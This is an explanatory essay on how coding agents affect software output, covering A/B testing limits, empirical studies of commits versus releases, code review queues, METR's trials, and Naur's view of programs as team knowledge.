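The limit on *t* comes from statistics. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give the number of users each group needs as

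*n* = 16σ² / δ²,

where σ² is the variance of whatever the team measures and δ is the smallest change it wants to detect. Suppose 3.7% of visitors buy something and the team wants to detect a rise of a tenth, to 4.07%. Then each group needs 41,642 visitors, and the two together need about 83,000. Ten such tests take about 830,000 visitors a quarter if each visitor takes part in only one. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many.

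The team could release the other 30 ideas untested. Going by Microsoft's figures, ten would help, ten would do nothing and ten would do harm. If the gains and losses are about the same size, they cancel out and the team is left with 30 more features to maintain. Most of the value of testing comes from throwing out the bad ideas.

It could also spread the same visitors over 40 smaller tests. A full-sized test detects a real improvement 80% of the time, and one with a quarter of the visitors detects it about 29% of the time. Forty small tests would therefore find about 3.8 real improvements, compared with 2.7 from ten full-sized ones. Finding roughly 40% more improvements would mean building four times as much, and more of the apparent successes would be flukes.

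A one-third success rate is high for a mature product. Kohavi and colleagues list success rates of 15% at Bing, about 10% at Booking.com and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search. At 8%, ten tests a quarter yield less than one improvement on average.

Large firms can run more tests by putting each user in several at once, and the biggest firms start more than 100 tests a day. Small firms can hardly use such tests because they have too few users. If the booking company has a few hundred dental practices as customers, it can't learn much by showing half of them a different settings page, so its product owner has to visit some practices and watch people use the software.

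Cheap building can still help by raising *p*. If a team makes 40 rough versions, shows them to a few users and tests the best ten, perhaps half of those will work instead of a third, giving five improvements instead of three. Cheap building also limits the harm when a product manager misjudges an idea. *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a Bing employee's proposal to change how ad headlines looked. It needed a few days of an engineer's time, but program managers gave it a low priority, and months passed before an engineer tried it. The change turned out to be worth more than 100 million dollars a year. With agents, someone would probably have tried it the same afternoon.

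Product leaders disagree about whether to test before releasing. According to an overview on the blog Elezea, Cat Wu of Anthropic treats the release itself as the test, because AI models improve so quickly that a plan can be out of date before the team finishes it. Leah Tharin, a former product leader at the document-tools company Smallpdf, replies that learning what people want depends on how many users a team can observe. Even with 50 million users, Smallpdf's experiments took weeks. Wu's method suits a product whose abilities change every few months, but someone still has to look at what users did and remove the failures. This slow step now happens after the release and takes just as long.

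Agents might eventually run the outer loop too. PostHog's *Why we're bullish on loops* describes a future with "self-driving products", in which an agent reads the usage data, changes the product and measures the result without being asked. PostHog sells tools for product teams, so it has an interest in promoting the idea. Agents can already summarise usage data and customer complaints, which should speed up the analysis, but they can't make users respond sooner.

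### Product people who write code

Product managers can also take on coding, and LinkedIn has formalised this. Lenny's Podcast's *Why LinkedIn is turning PMs into AI-powered “full stack builders”* describes how Tomer Cohen, then LinkedIn's chief product officer, replaced the company's training programme for associate product managers with one that teaches coding, design and product management together. LinkedIn's job advertisement, *Associate Product Builder (APB)*, offers a two-year post that combines the three roles. Applicants submit a working product instead of a résumé, according to a later interview with Cohen on Supra Insider.

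Elsewhere, product managers mostly use agents for prototypes. An interviewee in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that product managers now build a demo first because it costs so little. Some product managers in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) had taken up vibe coding, but they saw it as a way to be better at their own job and did not want the engineers' responsibilities. A prototype of the paused subscription could be very useful, since the product owner would see the locked lessons and realise that the request had left something out.

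Some firms let product people's code reach customers. *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report*, from DX, a company that measures developers' work, reports growing code contributions from designers and product managers. Atlassian, which makes project management software, is moving towards having everyone ship code, whatever their job title. Its article *The bottleneck keeps shifting* adds that as more bug reports then go to engineers, "you suddenly need more engineers again". 37signals had similar trouble with its designers' code.

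A product manager at the travel software company Tern is less positive about the work itself. In *Product is the bottleneck*, she describes spending a whole Saturday on one prototype with Claude Code and having almost nothing to show for it, because she couldn't debug what the agent had made. Newer models would probably have got her further. These accounts come from individual firms, several of which sell tools to such teams, and none of them shows how well product managers' code holds up after a year.

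### Demand for product managers

Job advertisements offer a rough check on Ng's argument. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) covers openings at more than 9,000 technology companies. In November 2026, openings for product managers were 56% higher than at the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers. Growth in engineering openings has slowed from 29% in 2024 to 15% in 2025 and 2.5% in the past year.

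Engineering job ads have fallen relative to product management ads, as Ng's account suggests, but by much less than a move to one engineer per product manager would require. If firms had advertised eight engineering jobs for every product management job at the start of 2023, these growth rates would have brought the number down to about 7.3. Teams like those Ng describes may exist, but they are too few to have changed what the industry advertises for.

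Job openings also don't always lead to hires. In the United States, hiring for both jobs has been flat or falling, although product managers' share of hiring across five core product roles rose from 16% in 2021 to 21%. Rachitsky infers that firms want more product managers and struggle to find good ones. Firms may also be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

Microsoft's layoffs in 2025 suggest that the company did not see deciding what to build as its main constraint, or that it expected engineers to take over that work from product managers. Elezea reports that Microsoft cut 1,985 jobs in Washington state, including those of 817 engineers and 373 product managers. That is about one product manager for every two engineers, a far higher ratio than in most teams.

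## Why faster coding has led to much smaller gains in shipped software

Once the product owner has decided what to build, the code still has to be reviewed and released. Developers who use coding agents write far more code than they used to but release only a little more software. Narayanan and Kapoor used this finding to support their sandwich argument. The best evidence for the finding comes from two large studies, one of public GitHub projects and one of work inside companies.

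### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues combined GitHub's public records with confidential data from Microsoft, GitHub's owner, on who used which AI tool. Because the tools weren't assigned at random, they ran a matched event study. They tracked developers' activity relative to the date each one adopted a tool, and compared each adopter with a similarly active developer who never adopted one. The comparison data came from exactly one year earlier, because by 2025 developers with no visible trace of AI use might have been using it privately. Before adoption, the two groups' activity moved in parallel. The table shows the estimated rise in adopters' weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after they started using a tool.

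| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agent beside the developer | Agent working alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | can't release | 1.3 times |

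With all three generations of tools combined, commits rise by 180%, the number of projects a developer contributes to by 50%, and releases by 30%. The only clear exception to the downward pattern is the lone agent's figure for pull requests, which it opens itself. The last column adds up the separate estimates because developers who adopt a new kind of tool usually keep the old ones. But the autocomplete figures describe people who subscribed in 2022 and the agent figures describe people who started in 2025, so nobody has followed one group of developers through all three.

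The full drop is steeper than the table shows, because these counts include only code that developers committed. In the SWE-chat logs of sessions with agents, more than half of the agents' code was never committed.

The percentages also average each developer's gain, so they are a poor guide to a team's total output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. Similarly, supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter, who already made about 21 a week. Full-time engineers probably resemble the most active quarter.

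The estimate for releases is the least reliable because it counted only developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption, which excluded most of the sample. Claude Code users released 29% more, while the gains for users of GitHub's own agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. To check the method, Demirer and colleagues applied it to Docker, a packaging tool without AI. Docker's adopters made 23% more commits, so part of any measured gain may come from people picking up new tools when their work gets busy, though this can't explain much of the 109%.

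### More apps, but no more use

GitHub's release counts don't measure whether anybody wanted the software, so Demirer and colleagues also tracked new programs on four marketplaces. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps on Google's Play Store had been falling for years but recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000. The number of new programs on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, hardly changed.

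They could also measure use for the App Store, the Play Store and Chrome, by counting the ratings or downloads that each month's new programs received in their first three months. The totals stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%, and that of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

The additional apps may be worse, or they may be just as good but users have no more attention to give them. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, though limited attention would fit Mironov's worry about customers with fixed budgets. App stores are also an odd place to look for effects on professional engineers, since they leave out the software that firms write for themselves and much of what they sell to other firms.

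### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain why the gains shrink between writing code and releasing software with a "weak-link" model, in which the slowest stage of production holds back the others. At each step from lines of code to a release, developers combine the output of the previous step with their own work checking and integrating it. How much of a gain gets through depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is well above 1, plentiful code can make up for scarce checking. If σ is near zero, extra code is of little use without more checking, just as extra bicycle frames are of little use without wheels.

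Take a single step in which code, *c*, and human effort, *h*, both start at 1 and have equal weight. Output is then

*y* = [½*c*^ρ + ½*h*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If agents double the code and human effort stays the same, output is (½ × ⅛ + ½)^(−1/3), or about 1.21, a gain of 21%. The gain is 26% with ten times the code and still 26% with unlimited code, when the first term falls to zero, so most of the possible gain comes from the first doubling.

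| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from twice the code | From ten times | From unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 155% | 700% |
| 1 | 41% | 216% | no limit |

The elasticity has a modest effect on the predicted gain in shipped software when the amount of code doubles, and a much larger effect when it grows tenfold. Agents have pushed the number of lines into that higher range, so an error in the estimated elasticity would change the prediction substantially.

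Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to autocomplete alone, because autocomplete helps only with typing lines and its gain has to pass through every later step. The values that best reproduced the fall from 228% more lines to 10% more releases were an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the incoming work, instead of the one half in the simple case. Applied across the five steps from lines to releases, these values give about 9% more releases for autocomplete, and barely more than that for unlimited code. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so they must have done something besides produce lines. In the model, help with a later step raises releases more because fewer bottlenecks remain after it.

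The figure of 0.25 comes from fitting a curve to a handful of data points from 2022, on the assumption that every step works alike, and Demirer and colleagues call it suggestive. Their finding that the gains shrink deserves more weight because they observed it directly.

The ceiling also assumes that people keep dividing their time as before. If agents take over the typing, developers can spend those hours on checking. If code is unlimited and developers shift to checking the half of their effort that went into writing, *h* doubles and output rises to about 2.5 times its old level instead of 1.26 times. In practice the shift would be smaller, since even before agents, developers at Microsoft spent only about a sixth of the day typing code. The people with time to spare may also lack the authority to approve a change.

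The formula implies that cutting staff reduces a firm's output more once agents have made code plentiful. Before agents, reducing the effort that goes into checking by a fifth would have lowered the simple firm's output by about 12%. With plentiful code, output is proportional to human effort, so the same cut lowers it by 20%.

A post on the blog muratbuffalo finds a similar ceiling using Amdahl's law, which uses the same arithmetic as Brooks to calculate how much a whole job speeds up when one part gets faster. If a tool makes a share *P* of the work *S* times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *P*) + *P*/*S*) times as fast. Setting *S* to the gain in commits and the result to the gain in releases gives a *P* of 32% to 36% for all three generations of tools. If *P* stays there, even instant commits would raise releases by only a little over half. The steady share suggests that newer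 tools have sped up commits but done little to speed up the steps from commit to release.

### Inside 718 firms

Chen and Stratton used data from Jellyfish, whose software lets firms track their engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 300 million work events, from code changes to calendar entries, recorded between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared each firm's change after it adopted agents with the change over the same months at firms that adopted later or not at all. This design, a staggered difference-in-differences, works if firms' adoption dates have little to do with how fast they were growing. That is plausible because legal approval, security checks and pilot projects take months at some firms and weeks at others.

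After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. These figures are much lower than those from GitHub, partly because they average over all engineers, including those who hardly use the agents.

To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues in Jira, a program firms use to track tasks. An issue counts as resolved once its code is in use. The number of resolved issues didn't rise significantly, and neither did the number of completed epics, which are whole features or projects. The estimates rule out a gain in output above 12%, so the true effect could be zero or a useful 10%. Chen and Stratton also checked whether firms had started writing bigger issues by training a model to predict how long each one would take an engineer, and the average predicted time didn't change.

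In a post about an early version of the study, Jellyfish suggests other reasons output might not rise. Engineers may spend the time they save on tests or on clearing technical debt, the shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Firms may also give agents mostly low-risk chores. Both kinds of work would be useful, but counting issues would miss some of the benefit.

Chen and Stratton attribute the smaller gains to code review. After agents arrived, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of pull requests went back for changes. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the paper, reports that reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although pull requests were no bigger. This suggests that the drafts were weaker as well as more numerous. The article also raises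 another possible explanation, that some firms tightened their approval rules after outages, which would slow reviews whether people or agents wrote the code.

Using LinkedIn data, Chen and Stratton found no detectable change in total employment after firms adopted agents, and they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. The evidence on engineers alone is much weaker, because the data rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. A firm with 100 engineers could have cut 13 of them because of agents and still fit the data.

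### How a review queue gets out of hand

A 23% rise in pull requests can increase waiting times by far more than 23%. Suppose that one senior engineer at the booking company reviews every pull request. A review takes an hour on average, so the engineer can do 40 a week. Colleagues send 32, which keeps the engineer busy 80% of the time and seems to leave room for more.

Pull requests don't arrive at even intervals, though, and some take much longer than an hour. Queueing theory's standard model treats both the arrivals and the length of each review as random. The average wait before a review starts is then

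*L*/(1 − *L*)

review-lengths, where *L* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. At 80% this is 0.8/0.2, or four hours. With 23% more pull requests, about 39 a week, the load is 98.4% and the wait is 0.984/0.016, about sixty hours. A colleague who used to get an answer the same day now waits a week and a half.

The backlog takes most of a year to get halfway to that average, so a firm may not notice the problem for months. If reviews of agents' code also take 5% longer, the load passes 100% and the queue grows for as long as the work keeps coming. Several reviewers sharing one queue would have shorter waits, but those waits would also grow long as the reviewers approached full load.

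Some firms have similar queues. Pipeline Mag quotes a junior engineer from Chen and Stratton's interviews who worked on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes and looked at them about once a week. An article from the publisher O'Reilly describes data on 28 million runs of CircleCI, a service that builds and tests code automatically. Developers were very active on their separate branches, but the amount of work reaching the main code was flat or falling.

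### How one company kept up

Firms' review queues don't grow to sixty hours, because engineers find ways around them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happened at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with no limit on spending on AI tools. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026, a period that includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

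The company met the target in the tenth month. The average developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. He and colleagues credit developers' own use of AI with a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest came from changes that affected all developers at once, which may or may not have been due to AI. If developers had been splitting up their work to hit the target, pull requests would have shrunk, but their median length grew from 35 lines to 61. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 but 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from chance and a bad sign for the long-lived programs that most need maintenance.

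By then the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled. If reviewers had been busy 80% of the time before, reading everything carefully would have taken 160% of the time they had.

Each reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. AI reviewers took on much of the rest, and late in the period the company approved some changes automatically. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Since there were three times as many pull requests, the number that no person had reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

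He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up no larger a share of pull requests, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. This gives supporters of replacement some reassurance, since a third of the changes were merged without human review and nothing visibly broke. But these measures would miss a slow leak of patients' records or code that becomes hard to change in three years. They also don't measure what colleagues fail to learn about the code when they approve changes without reading them.

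Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

AI reviewers can help an author before a colleague reviews the code. In *At Jellyfish, Turning On AI Code Review Doubled Our PR Throughput*, Irene Ng reports that at her own firm, pull request throughput was still about double nine months after the change, and reviewers requested 39% fewer changes. Jellyfish sells tools for measuring this kind of effect. The developers who used the AI reviewer also opened pull requests 82% smaller than those of colleagues who didn't, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

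The other remedy is to assign more people to the work that follows coding. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Mert Demirer recommends making teams smaller and moving the freed engineers to merging, releasing and maintaining software, or to additional projects. The plan reassigns existing engineers, and it works only if they know the code well enough to judge changes to it.

### METR's trials

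For about a year, the most quoted figure in this debate came from a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025, in which developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the design. 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the tasks were randomly assigned to allow AI or not. As Willison noted at the time, the developers thought AI had saved them about 20%. They mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now many releases old, so the slowdown is no longer a guide to what agents do. The developers' mistaken impression is still a reason to distrust such estimates.

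The follow-up started in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so the true effect could be zero for either group.

METR thinks these figures understate the true gain, because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part in the trial, which paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. One said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. Leaving out the tasks where agents help most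 lowers the measured gain, and METR is redesigning the trial.

METR's other methods have the opposite weakness. For one estimate, also from February 2026, METR had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff and judge how long each task would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper limit. In METR's May 2026 survey, the median participant reported working three times as fast but put the gain in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial.

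### Whether newer models close the gap

All of these numbers may be out of date. The developers in Demirer and colleagues' study adopted their tools by December 2025, and He and colleagues' data end in April 2026. Neither study covers Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, or GPT-6 Astra. Chen and Stratton have since extended their data to August 2026, with 445 million events from 655 firms. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) interprets the new version, dated 14 November, as support for his view that agents produce code faster than people can read it.

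Better models do seem to increase the gains from AI. Demirer and colleagues looked separately at developers who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks. These developers' gain in commits shrank and levelled off over the summer of 2025, then rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out that November. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose model stayed the same throughout, had no second rise. A different study, by He and colleagues, found instead that gains grew with each developer's accumulated use, and that AI users didn't pull further ahead of non-users after a new model came out. But by then only a few dozen developers in that study were still working without AI, too few for a precise comparison.

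Anthropic is probably the most informative firm to look at, since its staff get its models first. Its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. In July 2026, METR estimated the effect on researchers' total output, and every economic model it tried gave a gain of more than two times. For example, if coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output. The calculation assumes that an average line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. That may be generous, because people use AI to write code they would not otherwise have bothered with. Epoch AI makes the same point about OpenAI's Codex project, where the hours that engineers would have needed without AI overstate the real gain.

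Even so, a factor of two is much larger than any gain in the GitHub or Jellyfish data. The ceiling in the weak-link model holds only while some step needs a fixed amount of human effort. Models that write better first drafts or review code reliably would reduce that effort. If reviewers send agents' code back mainly because it is poor, newer models should help a great deal. They will help much less where only one engineer can approve a change and checks the queue once a week.

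Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, also said in a June 2026 talk, which O'Reilly describes, that verification, code review and security slow her team down, while writing code and tests rarely does any more.

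## What a software team knows that its code does not say

A reviewer who approves a change without reading it learns nothing from it, and the team may lack that knowledge years later, when somebody has to change the same code. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Peter Naur called such knowledge the theory of a program. He thought it was the main thing programmers produce and treated the code and its documents as secondary. A newer term, cognitive debt, describes the gap between what a system does and what its team understands of it.

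### Naur's two cases

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, people have a theory of an activity if they can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

His main case concerns a compiler that group A had written for a programming language and that worked very well. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly larger version of the language on a different computer, and decided to build on A's. A gave B the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. But when B showed A its plans, several of the major ones ignored existing facilities that the documents discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have ruined the design's simplicity. A's members saw this immediately and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure.

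Group B got the compiler it wanted with group A's help. Other programmers in B's organisation then took over the compiler without A's help. About ten years later, a member of A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible but that a jumble of additions had made it useless.

The other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The producer's fault-finders, who had worked on it full-time since the design stage, relied on their memory and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documents that would help. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had full documentation and training, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

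These are two anecdotes, and neither includes a comparison. Group B may have missed the existing facilities because no document could convey them, or because its members hadn't yet spent enough time with the compiler. Naur believed the first explanation. He argued that to fit a new demand into a program, a programmer has to see which of the program's existing abilities it resembles, and that nobody can reduce this judgement to rules, any more than they can for recognising a face or a tune.

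### A rule that looks pointless

Only one part of the booking program may send messages. Suppose the rest of the program puts messages on a list, and this part sends each one five minutes later. A new engineer gets a complaint that cancellation notices arrive late. As far as she can tell from the code, the list only causes the delay, so she changes the cancellation code to send its texts directly. Every test passes, and a colleague approves the change.

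Three months later, a dentist calls in sick. The receptionist cancels forty appointments, realizes they belong to a different dentist, and undoes the cancellation a minute later. Under the old rule, this would have removed the notices from the list before they went out, but now forty patients have a text telling them not to come.

Naur named three things that a programmer who has the theory can do, and each would have helped here. They can relate the program to the world, and so would know that receptionists make mistakes and usually notice within a minute or two. They can justify each part of the program, and might remember, for example, that the team first tried an "Are you sure?" box and that receptionists clicked it away without reading it. They can also fit a new demand into the existing design, in this case by shortening the wait for cancellations to two minutes.

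Naur pointed out that programmers can usually make a change in several ways that all make the program behave correctly. Some fit the theory and others are patches, and only someone who has the theory can tell them apart.

A one-line comment next to the list would have prevented the accident, though, and so would a test that cancels an appointment, undoes the cancellation and checks that no text goes out. Naur could reply that programmers can't write down a theory as a set of facts and hand it over. Programmers explain things when someone asks, and the engineers who built the list knew hundreds of such facts without knowing which one someone new to the code would need.

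### Life, death and revival

In Naur's terms, a program is alive while a team that has its theory controls changes to it. It dies when that team breaks up, even if the program keeps running and producing useful results. People notice the death only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

Naur called it "strictly impossible" for a new team to revive a program by rebuilding its theory from documents alone. Even with some help from the original team, he expected revival to be expensive and to produce a different theory that might not match the code. He thought the new team should instead discard the code and solve the problem afresh, which would cost no more and might cost less. To keep a program alive, newcomers need to work closely with people who already have the theory, much as a music student learns from a teacher. Naur concluded that firms can't treat programmers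 as replaceable parts and should give them permanent positions, like those of engineers and lawyers.

In a blog post also called *Programming as Theory Building*, a programmer accepts most of this but finds some of the steps weak, objecting that a theory can be helpful without being the most important product of programming. The blogger supports that claim with a common experience instead. Programmers who accidentally lose some code often find that they can rewrite it surprisingly quickly and that the new version is better, evidently because most of what the first attempt produced was still in their heads.

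### Open-source projects that lost their main developers

A project's truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave it without anyone who understands it. Researchers can't observe understanding, so they estimate it from records of who wrote the code. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, looked for the smallest group of developers who were the main authors of at least half of a project's files. That group was one person in 57% of 1,932 popular GitHub projects and two people in another 25%.

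They then looked for projects that had lost the whole group and checked whether anyone had since become a main developer. In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the study on a much larger sample that included many less popular projects.

| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Lost all main developers at least once | 16% | 90% |
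| Share of those that found a new one | 41% | 27% |
| Survivors, compared with the rest | younger | older |

Much of the difference between 16% and 90% probably comes from how the two studies counted. Avelino and colleagues treated developers as gone only if the project's latest commit came at least a year after their last one, so they didn't count projects that everybody dropped at once. Nourry and colleagues treated anyone as gone after a year without commits, so their figure includes projects that had ended. Many of those may have ended mainly because nobody wanted the software any more, rather than because knowledge was lost.

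The projects that somebody did take over are more useful evidence for assessing Naur's argument. In 86% of the surviving projects in the 2019 study, a single new main developer was enough. In about half, all the new main developers had contributed before the old team left, but in 41% they were all newcomers. Avelino and colleagues asked them what barriers they had faced. Of the 27 who answered, seven mentioned lack of time, five had trouble getting permission to change the project's main repository, and three mentioned lack of experience. Difficulty in understanding the code doesn't appear among the barriers.

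This is fairly strong evidence that strangers can revive a program, but the survey reached only people who had succeeded. The projects were also small. The typical surviving project had 54 files when the old team left, which one person can read in a few weeks. The survival rates are weak evidence about companies too, because a company can pay someone to take over.

### When staff leave a company

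Studies of large projects have measured how much code was written by people who have since left. *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (Wilson, 2021) reviews research by Peter Rigby and colleagues on Google's Chrome browser and a telecommunications system at Avaya. They counted a file as abandoned if at least 90% of its current lines came from people who had left. *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, by Nassif and Robillard, applies the same measure to eight open-source projects, including Chromium, on which Chrome is based.

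These losses come in bursts. In Kodi, a media player, 134 files lost their authors in an average quarter and about 1,069 did in the worst ones. In seven of the eight projects, at least a quarter of abandoned files went two years or more without a current developer changing them or anyone deleting them, and in five projects more than half did. An abandoned file may work well for years, so these figures measure risk more than actual harm.

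In the same studies, simulated departures of randomly chosen developers usually caused a greater loss of knowledge than the real departures did, probably because the people who had written the most code were less likely to leave. A firm that chooses whom to lay off by salary or department could therefore lose more knowledge than it would through ordinary resignations.

Authorship is a crude measure of who knows a piece of code, because people also learn code by reviewing it. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) also counts reviewers as people who know a file, and so finds a lower risk from turnover.

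Robillard's interviews with 27 developers and managers at three companies, reported in *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, give a clearer picture of what the loss is like for those who remain. They described guessing what the code was meant to do, and not knowing whether a customer had found a fault or misunderstood a feature. One developer worked more than eight hours a day for three or four days just trying to locate a problem. Another could not find the document meant to replace an expert without asking that expert. At one company, someone deleted the recordings of a departing colleague's explanations along with the rest of his files.

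Some of these people said that good documents could replace the person who had left, though most of them had come across documents that were missing, out of date or too general. They usually managed to rebuild the knowledge by reading code, running it and searching old support cases, but one manager said they "wasted much more time" than they would have with the expert there. Robillard also cites a study by Audris Mockus, who found that customers of one company were more likely to report defects after recent departures. This research suggests that losing colleagues makes later work slower and more prone to error, but seldom impossible.

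### Forgetting on an aircraft production line

Economists call a firm's loss of what it has learned organisational forgetting, and they have tried to measure how fast it happens. The best-known estimate comes from Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting*, which uses records of the hours Lockheed's workers spent on each of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners the firm built between 1970 and 1984.

Workers normally need less time for each plane as they gain practice. Plane number 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Then the hours began to rise again, although Lockheed was still building the same kind of plane. Benkard explained this by letting experience wear off. In each month *t*, the firm's experience is

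*E*ₜ = δ*E*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ₋₁,

where *q* is the number of planes it finished in the previous month and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. Benkard estimated δ at 0.96. Over a year, 0.96¹² or 61% survives.

A firm's skill therefore depends mainly on recent work. If Lockheed builds two planes a month for long enough, its experience settles at 2/(1 − 0.96), the equivalent of 50 planes, however many it has built in total. If it drops to one a month, its experience eventually falls to 25. Benkard also estimated that doubling experience cuts the hours per plane by 35% to 40%, so halving experience raises the hours by 54% to 67%.

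Other economists think the 61% exaggerates the forgetting. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analysed costs at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas. They found that strikes, parts shortages and airlines' demands for spares from half-built planes explained most of the rise in costs on the MD-80. Forgetting also explained less of Lockheed's costs once they allowed for shortages and strikes. During strikes, managers worked on the production line, and costs returned to normal soon afterwards. Their case is weaker for the Lockheed plane Benkard studied than for the MD-80, because they had no direct data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute.

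Neither estimate applies to software, because workers have to use their skill again for every plane, while a program runs even if nobody remembers how it works. A software firm can therefore lose a great deal of knowledge without noticing until it needs to change the program. This can happen even if nobody leaves. At one of the companies Robillard studied, four developers worked full-time on a client's project until the client cut the work to eight hours a month. The developers stayed with the company but forgot things they had never written down.

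### Systems that have outlived their authors

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, which is more than sixty years old. It runs on assembly code and COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960. Nearly all of the agency's other systems depend on it, directly or indirectly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) that work to replace the system began in 2009, that one important milestone slipped from 2014 to 2023, and that the IRS had spent 2 billion dollars by September 2024. In March 2025 the IRS paused the programme to reconsider its priorities.

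The IRS's system for business taxpayers dates from 1965. It costs 332 million dollars a year to run, according to *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*, an article from the taxpayers' campaign group NTU. The agency estimated in 2024 that replacing the system would cost 549 million dollars, and an independent assessment put the cost at 1.25 billion.

GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) lists the 11 federal systems that most need replacing, eight of which use outdated languages. Fewer and fewer people can maintain such systems, and agencies may have to pay extra for those who can. Agencies had finished modernising three of the ten systems on the 2019 list by February 2025.

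Old systems can also harm the people who depend on them. When unemployment claims surged in March 2020, some states were still processing them with COBOL programs. In *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, Navarrete (2026) found that benefits took longer to arrive in those states and credit and debit card spending fell 2.8 percentage points relative to states with newer systems.

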